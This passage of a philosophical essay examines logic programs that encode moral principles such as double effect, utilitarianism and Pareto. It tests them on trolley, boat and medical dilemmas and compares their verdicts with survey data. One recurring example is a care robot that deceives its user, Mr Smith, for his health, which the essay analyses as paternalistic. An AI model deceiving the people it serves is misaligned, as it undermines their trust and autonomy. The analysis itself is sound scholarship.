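There was no poison to neutralise, so no causal chain leads from the antidote to the victim's survival. A definition that follows causal chains, like that of Berreby and colleagues, would then give the right answer. But adding such detail is unlikely to distinguish the professor from the assistant, because they did the same thing.

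### Ranking by frequency alone

A programmer could keep the ranking but base it only on how often things happen. *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (Beckers and Vennekens, 2015) objects to using a single ranking for both statistics and norms. CP-logic is a language that attaches probabilities to causal rules. In the paper's model of the pens, the professor takes one with probability 0.7 and the assistant with probability 0.8, so both take one with probability 0.56.

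In this approach, norms are a second set of probabilities that describe how people should behave and don't affect what happens. For example, the professor's probability of 0.7 is paired with a normative probability close to zero. A programmer can then use the frequencies with or without the norms.

If the ranking uses frequencies alone, neither the professor nor the assistant counts as a cause of the shortage. Both did what they usually do, so an alternative in which either of them leaves the pen is less normal than what happened and is excluded. The basic definition of cause that Beckers and Vennekens start from has no such restriction, so it makes both of them full causes. Both approaches avoid the circularity, but neither reproduces the judgments about the pens that helped motivate the ranking.

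Judging normality by frequency can also excuse people who regularly behave badly. If the neighbour who promised to water the flowers is known to be unreliable, not watering them is normal for this neighbour, so the omission might not count as a cause. *Graded Causation and Defaults* credits Jonathan Livengood with asking whether people could escape moral responsibility by cultivating a reputation for negligence. Similarly, if most bystanders freeze in an emergency, a purely statistical ranking could imply that Hank causes no deaths by freezing.

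### Accepting the circle

Some circularity may be harmless. Hitchcock and Knobe argue that people's concept of causation is sensitive to norms because this helps them decide what to change. For example, a student who failed a test would not have failed if a lion had eaten the teacher, but it is more useful for the student to think about drinking less the night before. If the concept of causation exists to guide such decisions, norms belong in it.

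This defence works when the norms are known in advance. We can tell from the department's policy that the professor was the one who broke a rule before we ask what caused the shortage. Likewise, a railway could encode its safety rules in a program and use the program to work out who caused an accident.

Using norms to decide what counts as abnormal doesn't work for a norm such as "don't cause problems", because nobody can tell whether someone has broken it without first knowing what they caused. The doctrine of double effect has the same difficulty, since whether it forbids an action depends on whether the harm was a means to the good.

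A programmer could still build the ranking from settled norms, such as keeping promises, and use it to judge new cases. This would avoid the circularity as long as those norms didn't already cover the new action. In the footbridge case they do, because the norm against killing applies to the throw, and the dispute is about whether the throw is an exception.

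## What counts as good, and what causal facts leave open

The permission rule also requires that an action do something good. This could mean that the action has at least one good effect, or that it does more good than harm:

    Some good:        good(A) if causes(A, E) and value(E) > 0.
    Good on balance:  good(A) if total_value(A) > 0.

The difference between doing some good and doing good on balance matters in an example from *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2017). A doctor can give 100 patients an experimental treatment called Alpha, which will cure 15 of them and kill 20. One of the paper's principles forbids an action only if all its effects are bad, so it permits Alpha. Another, "benefits vs. costs", adds up the good and bad effects and forbids it.

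The Dresden group's wording, "does something good", suggests the more lenient definition. Under that definition, the rule would permit Alpha unless an exception applied. The only exception the group names is a direct intentional kill, which hardly describes a doctor trying to cure people, so the programmer would have to add an exception for actions that do more harm than good. This may be why Dietz Saldanha and colleagues expect to need a definition of "something bad" as well.

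The double-effect program by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord requires both that the net utility exceed a threshold and that the agent intend at least one good effect. The net utility must still exceed the threshold when the intended good is the only good counted. If Hank diverts the trolley only to save a picnic basket on the main track, the two lives he foresees saving don't count in this last test.

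Programs also differ on ties. Suppose a treatment cured 20 patients and killed 20. The benefits vs. costs principle would permit it, because it forbids only a negative total. HERA's double effect principle would forbid it, because it requires a total above zero.

### Three treatments and three measures

Berreby and colleagues keep their account of what is good separate from their causal model. A programmer can define good in terms of values or rights:

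- *Values.* An event is good if it displays a value, such as helpfulness, and bad if it displays the opposite. Other events are neither.
- *Rights.* An event that involves people is bad if it takes away a right, such as the right to life, and good if it doesn't. There is nothing in between.

The program multiplies the number of people an event affects by a weight for their group and a weight for the value or right at stake. It then adds the results for all the events an action causes.

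The doctor has two other treatments to choose from. Beta cures 30 patients and kills 25. Gamma cures 50 and kills 30, but 30 of the cures depend on organs from the patients who die. The remaining patients stay as they were. With every weight set to 1, the totals are as follows. The first row adds the Dresden group's measure, assuming that untreated patients would survive.

| Measure of good | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
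|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths avoided, compared with no treatment | −20 | −25 | −30 |
| Helpfulness (cured minus killed) | −5 | 5 | 20 |
| Right to life (not killed minus killed) | 60 | 50 | 40 |

If only deaths count, none of the treatments is good on balance. If helpfulness counts, Beta and Gamma are good and Gamma is best. If the right to life counts, all three are good and Alpha is best.

Berreby and colleagues applied eight moral principles to the three treatments, first with helpfulness as the good and then with the right to life. Changing the good altered four of the 24 verdicts, although the numbers of cures and deaths stayed the same. Alpha went from forbidden to permitted under both benefits vs. costs and double effect. Under act utilitarianism, which permits only the action with the highest total, the permitted treatment changed from Gamma to Alpha.

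The right-to-life totals are high because they count the patients who stay ill as a benefit. On this measure, a treatment that killed 99 patients and did nothing for the last one would still do some good. The weights also matter, because all three treatments would do more harm than good if a death counted twice as much as a cure. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that choosing weights isn't simple.

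### Counting harms that never happen

The good Hank does by changing the switch is to prevent two deaths, but he also brings about one. The 2017 rules of Berreby and colleagues count only events that an action brings about, so their benefits vs. costs rule would include only the one death and forbid the diversion. A programmer could avoid this by adding the definition of prevention from their earlier trolley program.

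Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's formula adds the utility of the conditions that an action starts and subtracts the utility of those it ends. The two people on the main track are still alive when Hank acts, so his action doesn't end any deaths. To count their rescue, we have to compare what happens with what would have happened otherwise. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord do simulate each trolley case with and without the action.

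The formula also adds up utilities at every moment up to a chosen horizon. A net saving of one life therefore counts as 1 over one moment and 3 over three. With a threshold of 2, the program would forbid Hank's diversion over the shorter horizon and permit it over the longer one. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe a longer horizon as making the doctrine stronger, but here it makes the doctrine more lenient.

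Some programs compare the situation before and after an action and attribute every change to the agent. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento and colleagues object that this can blame an agent for someone else's act. In their example, a hitman shoots one of the people on the track before the trolley changes course, and the program attributes that death to the person at the switch. Comparing the outcomes of two possible actions avoids this mistake if the hitman shoots either way, because the death then counts equally against both.

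### The Dresden preference clause

The Dresden program does compare two actions. With clearer variable names, its preference clause reads:

    prefer(A1, A2) if
        causes(A1, State1, Deaths)
        and causes(A2, State2, Deaths + d + More)
        and not ab_prefer(A1).

Here `d` is one death, and `Deaths` and `More` are possibly empty collections of deaths. A2 must therefore lead to at least one more death than A1. Injuries and cures make no difference.

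Because the clause compares early states as well as final ones, it yields four preferences in the bystander case, one for every pairing of the two actions:

| Preference | Deaths under the preferred action | Deaths under the other action |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the switch over doing nothing | 1, at the end | 2, at the end |
| Doing nothing over changing the switch | 0, at the start | 1, at the end |
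| Changing the switch over changing the switch | 0, at the start | 1, at the end |
| Doing nothing over doing nothing | 0, at the start | 2, at the end |

Only the first is intended. The program assumes that neither action is abnormal, so nothing blocks the other three.

The error is easy to miss because the permission clause uses only the intended preference, and the program gives the right verdict for Hank. But the number of people on the side track no longer matters. Suppose there are three people on the side track and two on the main track. Changing the switch still starts with no deaths and doing nothing still ends with two, so the clause still ranks changing the switch above doing nothing. The other conditions for permission also hold, because nobody would die if the side track were empty and the program assumes that the change isn't abnormal. As published, the program therefore permits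 Hank to kill three people to save two. Deckert and colleagues use the same preference clause in their talk.

*The Weak Completion Semantics* restricts the clause to final states by adding a condition, `aa`, that is true of a state if a further move is possible. For a final state, `aa` is unknown rather than false, so the correction also needs the `ctxt` operator, which turns "unknown" into "false". The bystander program then compares one death with two and no longer prefers doing nothing.

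The correction doesn't fully solve the problem with three people on the side track. To test for double effect, the programmer adds an imagined run in which the side track is empty. The permission clause requires both this run and the real one to be in the same program, and the action is named `change` in both. Because the imagined run ends with no deaths, the corrected clause can compare it with the two deaths from doing nothing and again rank changing the switch as better. Giving the imagined action its own name, such as `change_if_empty`, would fix this. The clause would then compare three deaths with two, and Hank would no longer have permission to change the switch.

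### An argument against the strong claim

Even a correct program needs someone to decide what to count. This suggests an argument against the strong claim, that permissibility follows from the causal model alone:

1. A causal model specifies what would happen under each action.
2. A verdict about permissibility also requires values and a moral principle.
3. Values and moral principles are not among the causal facts.
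4. Therefore, permissibility doesn't follow from the causal model alone.

The first premise is close to a definition, although a model can include facts about people's attitudes as well as about trolleys. It might include the fact that most patients would rather stay ill than risk death. That would still be a fact about what patients want, and the doctor would have to decide how much it matters.

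The three treatments support the second premise, since changing only the measure of good changed the verdicts. One possible counterexample is a program with no values in it. For each principle, Berreby and colleagues include a line that makes an action permissible if nothing shows it to be impermissible:

    permissible(A) if action(A) and not impermissible(A).

If a programmer deletes every rule about what is impermissible, the remaining line uses default negation to permit every action on the program's list. That line is itself a moral principle, that whatever isn't forbidden is permitted. A cautious programmer could replace it with a line that forbids every action until something justifies it, without changing any causal fact.

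A logic program can make `permissible(change)` true only if it is the head of some rule. The causal rules have heads such as `hit` and `saved`, so someone has to write another rule that derives permission from them.

### Is and ought

The third premise is a version of a point from David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume noticed that writers on morality move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how the second can follow from the first.

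In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) use a recent formulation by Daniel Singer: "There are no valid arguments from non-normative premises to a relevantly normative conclusion." The word "relevantly" excludes logical tricks, such as inferring "Either the lamp is on or Hank may change the switch" from "The lamp is on". That conclusion mentions permission but gives Hank no guidance.

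Kim and colleagues illustrate the mistake with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from people on Twitter. When some of them sent it racist and misogynistic messages, it replied in the same way. The fact that people talk like this doesn't show that they, or a chatbot, ought to. Kim and colleagues accept that adding the premise that machines ought to share our values, whatever those are, would connect the facts to a conclusion about what machines should do. But they ask what facts could justify that premise.

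A computer can learn moral rules by generalising from examples, but the examples have to include moral judgments. Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2019), in *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming*, describe a customer-service chatbot that learns from a few answers a trainer has labelled by hand. In the first example, the chatbot calls a product a healthy way to lose weight without evidence, and the trainer labels this unethical. The learning program starts with the rule that every answer is unethical. After an acceptable answer backed by evidence, it narrows the rule to answers without evidence.

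Moral naturalists, who hold that moral facts are a kind of natural fact, would reject the third premise. On one version of this view, goodness could turn out to be human flourishing, much as water turned out to be H₂O. A causal model with a variable for flourishing would then already contain a variable for goodness.

If this is right, the facts may determine what is permissible, but a program still couldn't derive it from the facts alone. A computer can't work out where the water is from a list of the positions of H₂O molecules unless someone adds that water is H₂O. Similarly, the programmer would have to add a line such as `good(E) if flourishing(E)`. A naturalist can call that line a definition rather than a moral choice, but people who disagree about what goodness is will disagree about the line.

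The philosopher John Searle tried another route in 1964. Someone who says "I promise to pay you five dollars" in the right circumstances has made a promise. Making a promise means taking on an obligation, so the person ought to pay. Critics reply that the argument assumes we already accept the practice of promising and its rules. A logic program would need a rule for this step:

    ought(pay) if promised(pay) and not ab.

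Without the rule, the program can record that someone made a promise but not that they ought to keep it. Searle could say that the rule only states what "promise" means. But the programmer would still have to decide which exceptions make `ab` true, and the meaning of the word doesn't settle whether one may break a promise to save a life.

### Letting facts settle the test

Kim and colleagues propose that ethical theory should supply and justify the principles. Each principle implies a "test proposition" about a particular plan, and observation determines whether that proposition is true. If it is false, the plan is unethical.

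A plan consists of an action and the agent's reasons for it. The generalization principle requires the following of an agent *a* who does *A* for reasons *C*:

    a can rationally believe it is possible that
        everyone with reasons C does A,
        and a has reasons C,
        and a does A.

Suppose someone steals a watch from a shop because they want it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would install better security, and the thief could no longer get away with it. The test proposition is therefore false, and the theft is wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners how they would react to widespread theft.

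A small causal model could represent the shop owners' answer:

    security if widespread_theft.
    get_away if not security.

An intervention that makes `widespread_theft` true makes `get_away` false. This result depends on the causal model, since the thief's plan would pass this test if shops never reacted. But neither line implies that a plan has to pass the test.

The result also depends on how one describes the agent's reasons. Kim and colleagues state them as the most general conditions that the agent takes to justify the action. Suppose a thief would steal only when alone in a shop during a power cut. These conditions are so rare that shops might not react even if everyone who met them stole, so the plan could pass. The other two principles might still forbid it.

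One of these is a utility principle, which requires that a plan be expected to produce at least as much total utility as any other available plan that satisfies the remaining principles. Kim and colleagues apply it to a driver who wants to join a busy road without waiting for a gap. In some countries other drivers expect this and make room, but elsewhere it could cause a crash, so the principle can permit the manoeuvre in one country and forbid it in another. Popular opinion matters here because it affects what other drivers will do. This is a good way to use facts about people's norms without treating them as moral verdicts.

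The third principle concerns autonomy. Without informed consent, an agent must not adopt a plan that it has to regard as incompatible with someone else's ethical plans. Suppose a pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. Braking satisfies the principle because the driver can believe that the car behind might stop in time, even if this is unlikely. Failing to brake violates it because the driver can't believe that the pedestrian would be unharmed, so the driver should brake.

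This principle seems to forbid both options for Foot's trolley driver, who must choose between two tracks with people on them. In the trolley programs, a person on the trolley's track is certain to die, so either choice is incompatible with somebody's plans. Yet everyone Thomson asked thought that the driver may turn the trolley. Kim and colleagues don't claim that their three principles are a complete list, but adding more wouldn't make either choice permissible, because each principle is a necessary condition for acting ethically.

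They also don't try to prove their principles in the paper, but appeal to a tradition that derives ethics from consistency. In this tradition, if I think certain reasons justify my action, I must accept that they justify the same action for anyone else who has them. If that derivation succeeds, moral principles are neither causal facts nor something a programmer is free to choose. A verdict could then follow from a causal model and the requirements of rational consistency. That would come closer to the strong claim than any of the trolley programs, but those requirements would still come from outside the causal model.

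### What is left of the weak claim

The work on "good" gives some support to the weak claim, which allows a few general moral inputs. Once Berreby and colleagues had specified that curing is helpful and killing is harmful, their program could compare all three treatments without anyone entering a verdict for each. To this extent, the fourth premise is right that a programmer can specify "good" without deciding every case by hand.

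Besides giving each outcome a value, the programmer must decide whether preventing a harm counts as doing good, what to compare an action with, how far ahead to look, and how large a benefit has to be. All of these can be general settings, but they can change a verdict, as the examples of Alpha and the time horizon show.

Some settings also transfer to new cases better than others. A programmer can apply the right to life to the trolley cases by adding only that a collision takes away the victim's life. But to apply helpfulness, the programmer must decide whether diverting a trolley towards one person to save two is helpful, which is very close to deciding whether Hank may do it.

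## Choosing which moral principle to program

Once a programmer has given every outcome a value, the program still needs a moral principle to turn those values into a verdict. HERA lets a user apply several principles to the same model. Lindner and colleagues do this for three dilemmas: the trolley, the overloaded boat and the care robot that lies to Mr Smith.

    Trolley:  one_dies = throw_switch
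              five_die = not throw_switch

    Boat:     ship_sinks = not throw_man
              man_dies = throw_man or ship_sinks
              others_die = ship_sinks

    Lie:      false_belief = lie
              motivated = false_belief
              exercises = motivated
              healthy = exercises

In the trolley and boat models, each death has a utility of −1 and each survival +1. The boat carries three other people, so their deaths count as −3. In the third model, the false belief has a utility of −1, Mr Smith's good health +5 and his poor health −5.

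The utilitarian principle permits only the option with the highest total. Throwing the switch scores 4, compared with −4 for refraining. Throwing the man overboard scores 2, compared with −4 for refraining, and lying scores 4, compared with −5 for refraining. Under double effect, the five conditions described earlier apply.

The Pareto principle permits any option that no other option dominates. One option dominates another if it keeps all the other's good consequences, adds no bad ones and improves at least one thing. Throwing the switch doesn't dominate refraining, because it kills someone who would otherwise live. Refraining doesn't dominate throwing the switch either, so the principle permits both. It would still permit both if a million people were on the main track, because it doesn't compare how many people die under each option.

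| Principle | Throw switch | Refrain | Throw man | Refrain | Lie | Refrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Permitted | Not applicable | Permitted | Not applicable | Forbidden | Not applicable |
| Pareto | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |

The equations and utilities are the same in every row, so the differences between rows come only from the principles.

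Lindner and colleagues mark refraining as "not applicable" under double effect because refraining has no direct consequences in their models, but elsewhere in the paper they write that double effect permits refraining from the switch and from the lie. Applied literally, the five conditions would forbid refraining, because with no consequences the total utility is 0 and the fifth condition requires more than 0. The care robot would then be permitted neither to lie nor to refrain from lying.

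### The man who would have drowned anyway

Lindner and colleagues defend the double-effect verdict on the boat by pointing out that the throw is not a but-for cause of the man's death, since he would have drowned anyway. This is true in the model, but it doesn't explain the verdict, because HERA's conditions would permit the throw even if he could have survived the sinking, as the one-man raft example showed.

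The Pareto principle's verdict does depend on the raft. The principle forbids refraining unless there is a raft, in which case it permits refraining because that would save the man.

The original verdict is defensible, since one death is better than four and the man loses little by dying sooner. But the explanation is faulty, which matters because Lindner and colleagues built a robot, IMMANUEL, that explains its verdicts to people. If IMMANUEL told the crew that the throw was permissible because the man would have drowned anyway, it would be citing a fact that made no difference to the verdict.

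### The Dresden verdicts and neutrality

Dietz Saldanha and colleagues also get different verdicts from different principles. In their three trolley cases, utilitarianism always permits the life-saving act, the doctrine of triple effect forbids it only in the footbridge case, and the doctrine of double effect permits it only in the bystander case.

Like Pereira and Saptawijaya, this group programs such principles without endorsing them. This is sensible for research, because programming a principle can reveal what it implies, as in the boat example.

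Staying neutral is harder when a machine has to act. A robot at Ned's switch will either divert the trolley or not, and its designers are responsible for which it does. Even the Dresden paper isn't neutral throughout. It takes for granted that a purely utilitarian view isn't allowed when people would die, and the permission clause it gives implements the doctrine of double effect.

### Running several principles at once

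Lindner and colleagues think designers should combine several moral theories instead of trying to pick the right one. They argue that a plan that satisfies several principles is likely to be acceptable to more people. When the principles disagree, the robot can hesitate and ask a human. Designers can also use different principles to give robots different personalities.

The second argument is the strongest, because conflict between principles may indicate that a case is hard. Lindner and colleagues cite a psychological study in which the utilitarian and Pareto principles conflicted in exactly the cases that people rated as morally difficult. In HERA's table, these two principles conflict in the trolley and lie cases but give the same result in the boat case.

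Asking a human works for the care robot, because Mr Smith's exercises can wait. It doesn't work for a robot with a few seconds to decide about a trolley. That robot needs a rule for combining the verdicts, and the Dresden cases show how much depends on the rule:

| Rule for combining the three principles | Bystander | Loop | Footbridge | Equivalent to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three must permit the act | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Double effect |
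| At least two must permit it | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Triple effect |
| At least one must permit it | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Utilitarianism |

In these cases, choosing a combining rule is the same as choosing one of the three principles.

Combining principles can also produce verdicts that no sensible principle would give. Double effect forbids the care robot to lie, and the utilitarian principle forbids it to refrain from lying, so if the robot may do only what every applicable principle permits, it may do neither. A majority vote would permit the lie by two to one.

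A vote also depends on which principles the designer includes. Woodgate and Ajmeri's *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (2022) reviews 60 papers and arranges their ethical principles in a taxonomy with 25 nodes. It recommends drawing on a variety of principles, with fairness as the overall goal. It also finds that researchers discuss utilitarianism much more than a principle such as "do no harm", perhaps because utilitarianism is better known. A designer who picked principles by how often they appear in the literature would therefore favor outcome-based reasoning regardless of its merits.

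Another option is to weight verdicts by confidence. HERA does this for uncertainty about values, though not for uncertainty about principles. In one example, a robot must either bake a cake or kill three people, and doesn't know whether cakes and deaths are good or bad. It starts with four equally likely models, one for each combination. It assumes that people are four times as likely to praise something if it is good than if it is not, and uses the same ratio for punishing bad things. After it sees someone praise a cake and someone punish a killing, its confidence that each action is permissible is:

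| Principle | Baking the cake | Killing three people |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Double effect | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Pareto | 0.96 | 0.36 |

The robot learns about values from evidence, but the evidence doesn't determine which principle to use or how confident the robot must be before it acts. Someone could assign probabilities to the principles as well, but would then have to justify those probabilities.

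A programmer who runs several principles must still choose which ones to include and how to combine their verdicts. Using several does help when the principles agree, because any reasonable combining rule will then give the same verdict.

### Letting public law decide

If reasonable people disagree about the principle, a programmer may have no right to choose it for them. In *Rightful Machines*, Wright (2018) argues that machines should follow public standards of justice instead of anyone's private ethics. The argument starts from Immanuel Kant's distinction between duties of right, which others may enforce, and duties of virtue, which they may not. Because people are moral equals, nobody has the authority to impose a personal view when rights conflict. Only public laws to which everyone could consent have the authority to settle such conflicts. A law that reserved power for a hereditary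 class would fail this test.

Wright objects to programming double effect because it depends on intentions, which nobody can enforce. Someone who diverts a trolley for fun has the same legal duties as someone who does it to save five people. A machine can comply with duties of right without having motives, and its programmer doesn't have to decide what it intends. In a later paper, also titled *Rightful Machines*, Wright (2022) adds that machines acting on ethical ideals might manage people's lives paternalistically, as the robot does when it deceives Mr Smith for the sake of his health.

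Wright argues that in the footbridge case, the law already forbids forcing the heavy man to die to help others, and that this overrides Ian's private opinion that saving more lives is better. Foot's trolley driver is in a different position because a driver has a legal duty of care towards the people on both tracks.

The 2018 thesis includes an answer set program for these two cases. One rule forbids killing if it is murder, and another permits killing out of necessity. Necessity requires, among other things, that the killing be a lesser evil than the alternative, and any act counts as a lesser evil than murder. On the footbridge, letting the five die isn't murder, so the necessity rule doesn't apply and the only solution forbids the push. In the driver's case, both options count as murder, and the program has three solutions. All three forbid staying on course, but one forbids turning, one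 permits it and one leaves it undecided. Wright takes this to show that the case is a real dilemma, which public law must resolve.

Wright also criticises Pereira and Saptawijaya for treating a controversial principle as authoritative and for writing their trolley programs to produce the verdicts they wanted. The second criticism applies to Wright's program too. Its facts include that the driver kills by staying on course, but not that Ian kills by letting the five die. Wright has a legal reason for this, since Ian has no prior duty to keep the trolley from hitting anyone, but the programmer applied that reason rather than having the computer derive it. It is also less clear which fact to enter for Hank, who isn't the driver but controls where the trolley goes.

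Another difficulty is that legal rules may have been written for a purpose other than guiding a machine's choices. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* describes a self-driving car that can't stop before hitting five people illegally crossing a highway, but could swerve and kill a motorcyclist instead. If the law makes the manufacturer pay for every death regardless of fault, it will program the car to swerve, because one death costs less than five. If victims who were at fault can't recover damages, it will program the car to hit the five. The paper accepts both results as legitimate. But legislators wrote those rules to settle who pays after an accident, so it is doubtful that they also decided who should die in one.

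The law also leaves many choices open. *Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* concludes that where the law does not settle a conflict, one may resolve it as one wishes, whereas Wright's fallback is to minimise violations of rights. Many lies are legal, so a care robot that followed the law might still need an ethical principle to decide whether to deceive Mr Smith. Wright's approach works best as a limit on what programmers may do, and they still have to choose a principle within that limit.

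### The charge of irrationality

A different objection is that double effect is a mistake. Pereira and Saptawijaya's 2009 program looks ahead at the consequences of each option and then applies double effect. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Human errors, human values*, describes this as working hard to "cripple a reasoning system by encoding human irrationality into its logic".

The post's best argument is that nobody has a general method for distinguishing human values from human errors. For example, people want to punish criminals even when there is a cheaper, painless way to prevent crime. Most readers of an earlier post by the same writer called this desire an error because it evolved to reduce crime, which other methods do better. But the desire for sex evolved for reproduction, which people could also achieve more efficiently, and few would call that desire an error. Until someone can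 explain the difference, a programmer can't tell whether reluctance to push the man is a value to preserve or an error to remove.

One commenter suggests looking for symmetries. If people judged a trolley case and an otherwise identical subway case differently, one judgment would have to be wrong. This works when everyone agrees that a difference is irrelevant. But defenders of double effect think the difference between pushing a man and throwing a switch matters, so the method can't settle the dispute with them.

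Another reply is that calling double effect irrational assumes utilitarianism, and so adds nothing to calling it non-utilitarian. According to the post, finding a method would first require agreement that only utilitarian ethics is valid. On that assumption, double effect is an error whenever following it leads to more deaths, but someone who accepts double effect has no reason to grant the assumption.

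Some commenters defend the ban on pushing even on utilitarian grounds, arguing that people who believe a terrible act will serve the greater good are usually wrong. The man might fight back, or the push might come too late. A machine would have less experience of unexpected situations than a person. A single case of a robot pushing someone off a bridge could also do lasting damage to public trust. Finally, a fixed rule is faster to apply than a full calculation.

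These are good reasons to put such a rule in a real machine, but they don't support the verdict in the trolley programs, where the push is certain to work and nobody hears about it afterwards. The same reasons would also favour removing the rule if machines became reliable enough and people came to trust them.

### Rules for machines and rules for people

Most of these arguments assume that a machine should do what a person ought to do in its place. Lindner and colleagues note that people may expect different decisions from robots than from humans, which casts some doubt on programming existing moral theories into robots. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, argue that the assumption is false because it is sometimes permissible to program a machine to do what would be wrong for a person to do.

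Their first reason is that other people can know in advance how a machine will behave. Suppose a police force replaces its hostage negotiators with robots that respond to any kidnapping with lethal force that would also kill the hostages. If every potential kidnapper knows this, there may be no kidnappings. Programming the robots this way could then be permissible, although it would be wrong for an officer to order such an attack during an actual kidnapping.

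The second reason is that programmers often don't know who will benefit and who will suffer. In one of Francis and Karhu's examples, three unconscious patients have the same disease, which will soon take one of three equally likely forms. Each form is harmless to a different one of the patients and fatal to the other two. A drug reverses this, killing the patient who would have lived and saving the two who would have died. The robot must give it to all three patients or to none.

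Once a doctor knows which form the disease has taken, giving the drug means killing one healthy patient to save two others. Francis and Karhu expect most people to reject this. But if someone has to program the robot before the disease develops, programming it to give the drug lowers each patient's risk of death from two thirds to one third, and so seems permissible.

The example works only for people who think an act can be wrong because of a harmful side effect even when it saves more lives. HERA's conditions for double effect would probably permit the drug even when the doctor knows who will die, because that patient's death is a side effect and two lives outweigh one. A utilitarian would permit it too, and so would see no difference between the doctor and the robot to explain.

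The philosopher Johann Frick would reject the robot program. Frick's test requires every stage of a procedure, including any stage that a machine carries out, to be justifiable to each person at the time. The stage at which the robot kills a known patient fails this test. Frick supports the test with the example of an imagined machine that picks ten of 100 paralysed children by lottery, kills them in medical experiments and uses the results to cure the rest.

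Francis and Karhu reply that a machine's behaviour can be neither justified nor unjustified, so only the human decision to program it needs a justification. They also change Frick's example so that a button kills ten children at random and doctors then study the bodies, a use to which none of the children objected. No stage now harms a known child to help the others, so this version should pass Frick's test, yet it seems just as wrong. Something other than the test must therefore explain what is wrong with the original.

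The problem is harder if the doctor can still stop the robot after learning who will die. It would be irrational to program the robot to give the drug and then stop it every time. Francis and Karhu suggest limiting their claim to machines that nobody can stop. Alternatively, the programming may work like a fair lottery, which can justify an unequal result that would otherwise be wrong.

Francis and Karhu's reasoning about risk also applies to the footbridge. Suppose the programmer of a robot on the bridge knows that two people will be on the track and one beside the robot, and that each person is equally likely to be in any of the three positions. Programming the robot to push lowers each person's risk of death from two thirds to one third, exactly as the drug does. The same reasoning could support a machine that kills healthy people for their organs, which Francis and Karhu acknowledge most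 people would find abhorrent. They claim only that a lower risk for everyone provides some justification, so a programmer would still need to decide when that justification outweighs the wrong of using someone's body.

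## How the verdicts compare with human judgments

The Dresden group compares its programs' verdicts with ordinary people's judgments as well as with moral theories. In their talk, Deckert and colleagues compare the verdicts of the three principles with the share of people who call the action permissible: 85% in the bystander case, 56% in the loop case and 12% in the footbridge case. The talk cites *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), which reports 89%, 56% and 11%, but the majority verdict is the same in each case.

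### The survey behind the percentages

About 5,000 people from 120 countries, most of them English-speaking, took the test on a website in 2003 and 2004. Each person read three dilemmas and a control story with an obvious answer. Hauser and colleagues used only each person's answer to the first dilemma, because earlier answers can influence later ones. The percentages for different cases therefore come from different people.

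All the stories had five people on the main track. In a second loop case, the man on the side track stands in front of a heavy object that stops the trolley, so his death is a side effect.

| Case | People who permit it | Utilitarian | Triple effect | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side track | 89% | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| Loop, object stops trolley | 72% | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
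| Loop, man slows trolley | 56% | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Footbridge | 11% | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Triple effect, as the Dresden group understands it, is the only one of the three principles that agrees with the majority every time.

The two loop cases differ only in whether the harm is a means, and making it a means lowers approval by 16 percentage points. Approval drops another 45 points between the ordinary loop and the footbridge, although both use a man's body to stop the trolley. The distinction that the double-effect programs are built to compute therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap in approval between the side track and the footbridge.

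The order of the two loop cases was the same in every demographic group large enough to test. The majority verdict on the ordinary loop was less stable, since 49% of men and 61% of women permitted the diversion.

### Judgments without reasons

Hauser and colleagues asked people who had permitted the side-track diversion but not the push to explain the difference. They counted an explanation as sufficient if it correctly named any factual difference between the stories, even an unimportant one. They set aside 267 of the 597 answers because they were blank or added assumptions, for example that a man's body can't stop a train. Of the rest, only 30% were sufficient. The figure was 41% for people who had read moral philosophy and 27% for everyone else.

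People did even worse at explaining their judgments of the two loop cases, where the only relevant difference is between a means and a side effect. Only three of 23 usable explanations were sufficient. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) found a similar gap in *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*. When physical contact or the difference between acting and failing to act affected people's judgments, they generally mentioned it, but they generally didn't mention the difference between means and side effects.

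One explanation is that people follow moral rules they can't state, much as they follow rules of grammar. English speakers know that "Him loves her" is wrong, but few can say why. *Reviving Rawls's Linguistic Analogy* (Hauser, Young and Cushman, 2008) calls the rules that produce a judgment "operative" and the rules people can put into words "expressed".

The best-known version of this idea is the moral grammar hypothesis, which holds that humans have an innate moral faculty like the one many linguists propose for language. Mikhail (2007), in *Universal moral grammar*, argues that two unconscious rules explain a very large class of trolley cases. One forbids intentional battery (roughly, deliberately inflicting harmful contact on someone), and the other is the principle of double effect. Mikhail writes that the evidence gives the idea of an innate faculty "at least modest support".

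The hypothesis suits logic programming well, because a short list of rules can produce verdicts on any number of cases. Because Ned needs the trolley to hit the man, the two rules seem to forbid his diversion, but a small majority of people permit it. The rules do correctly predict that approval will drop when the man becomes the means.

According to *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, a moral grammar also needs principles that generate every possible intuition and assign each a structure, so a list of known intuitions isn't enough. The Dresden permission clause resembles an entry in such a list, since it works only with exactly two people on the main track. The double-effect rules of Berreby and colleagues are closer to a grammar because they mention no particular track or number of people.

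### Moving the threat or moving the victim

The programs may also lack a causal feature that matters to people. Waldmann and Dieterich, in *Throwing a Bomb on a Person*, compared actions that redirect a threat with actions that move a victim. In one dilemma, a bomb is about to kill nine restaurant guests. In one version, someone could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest; in the other, someone could throw one guest onto the bomb.

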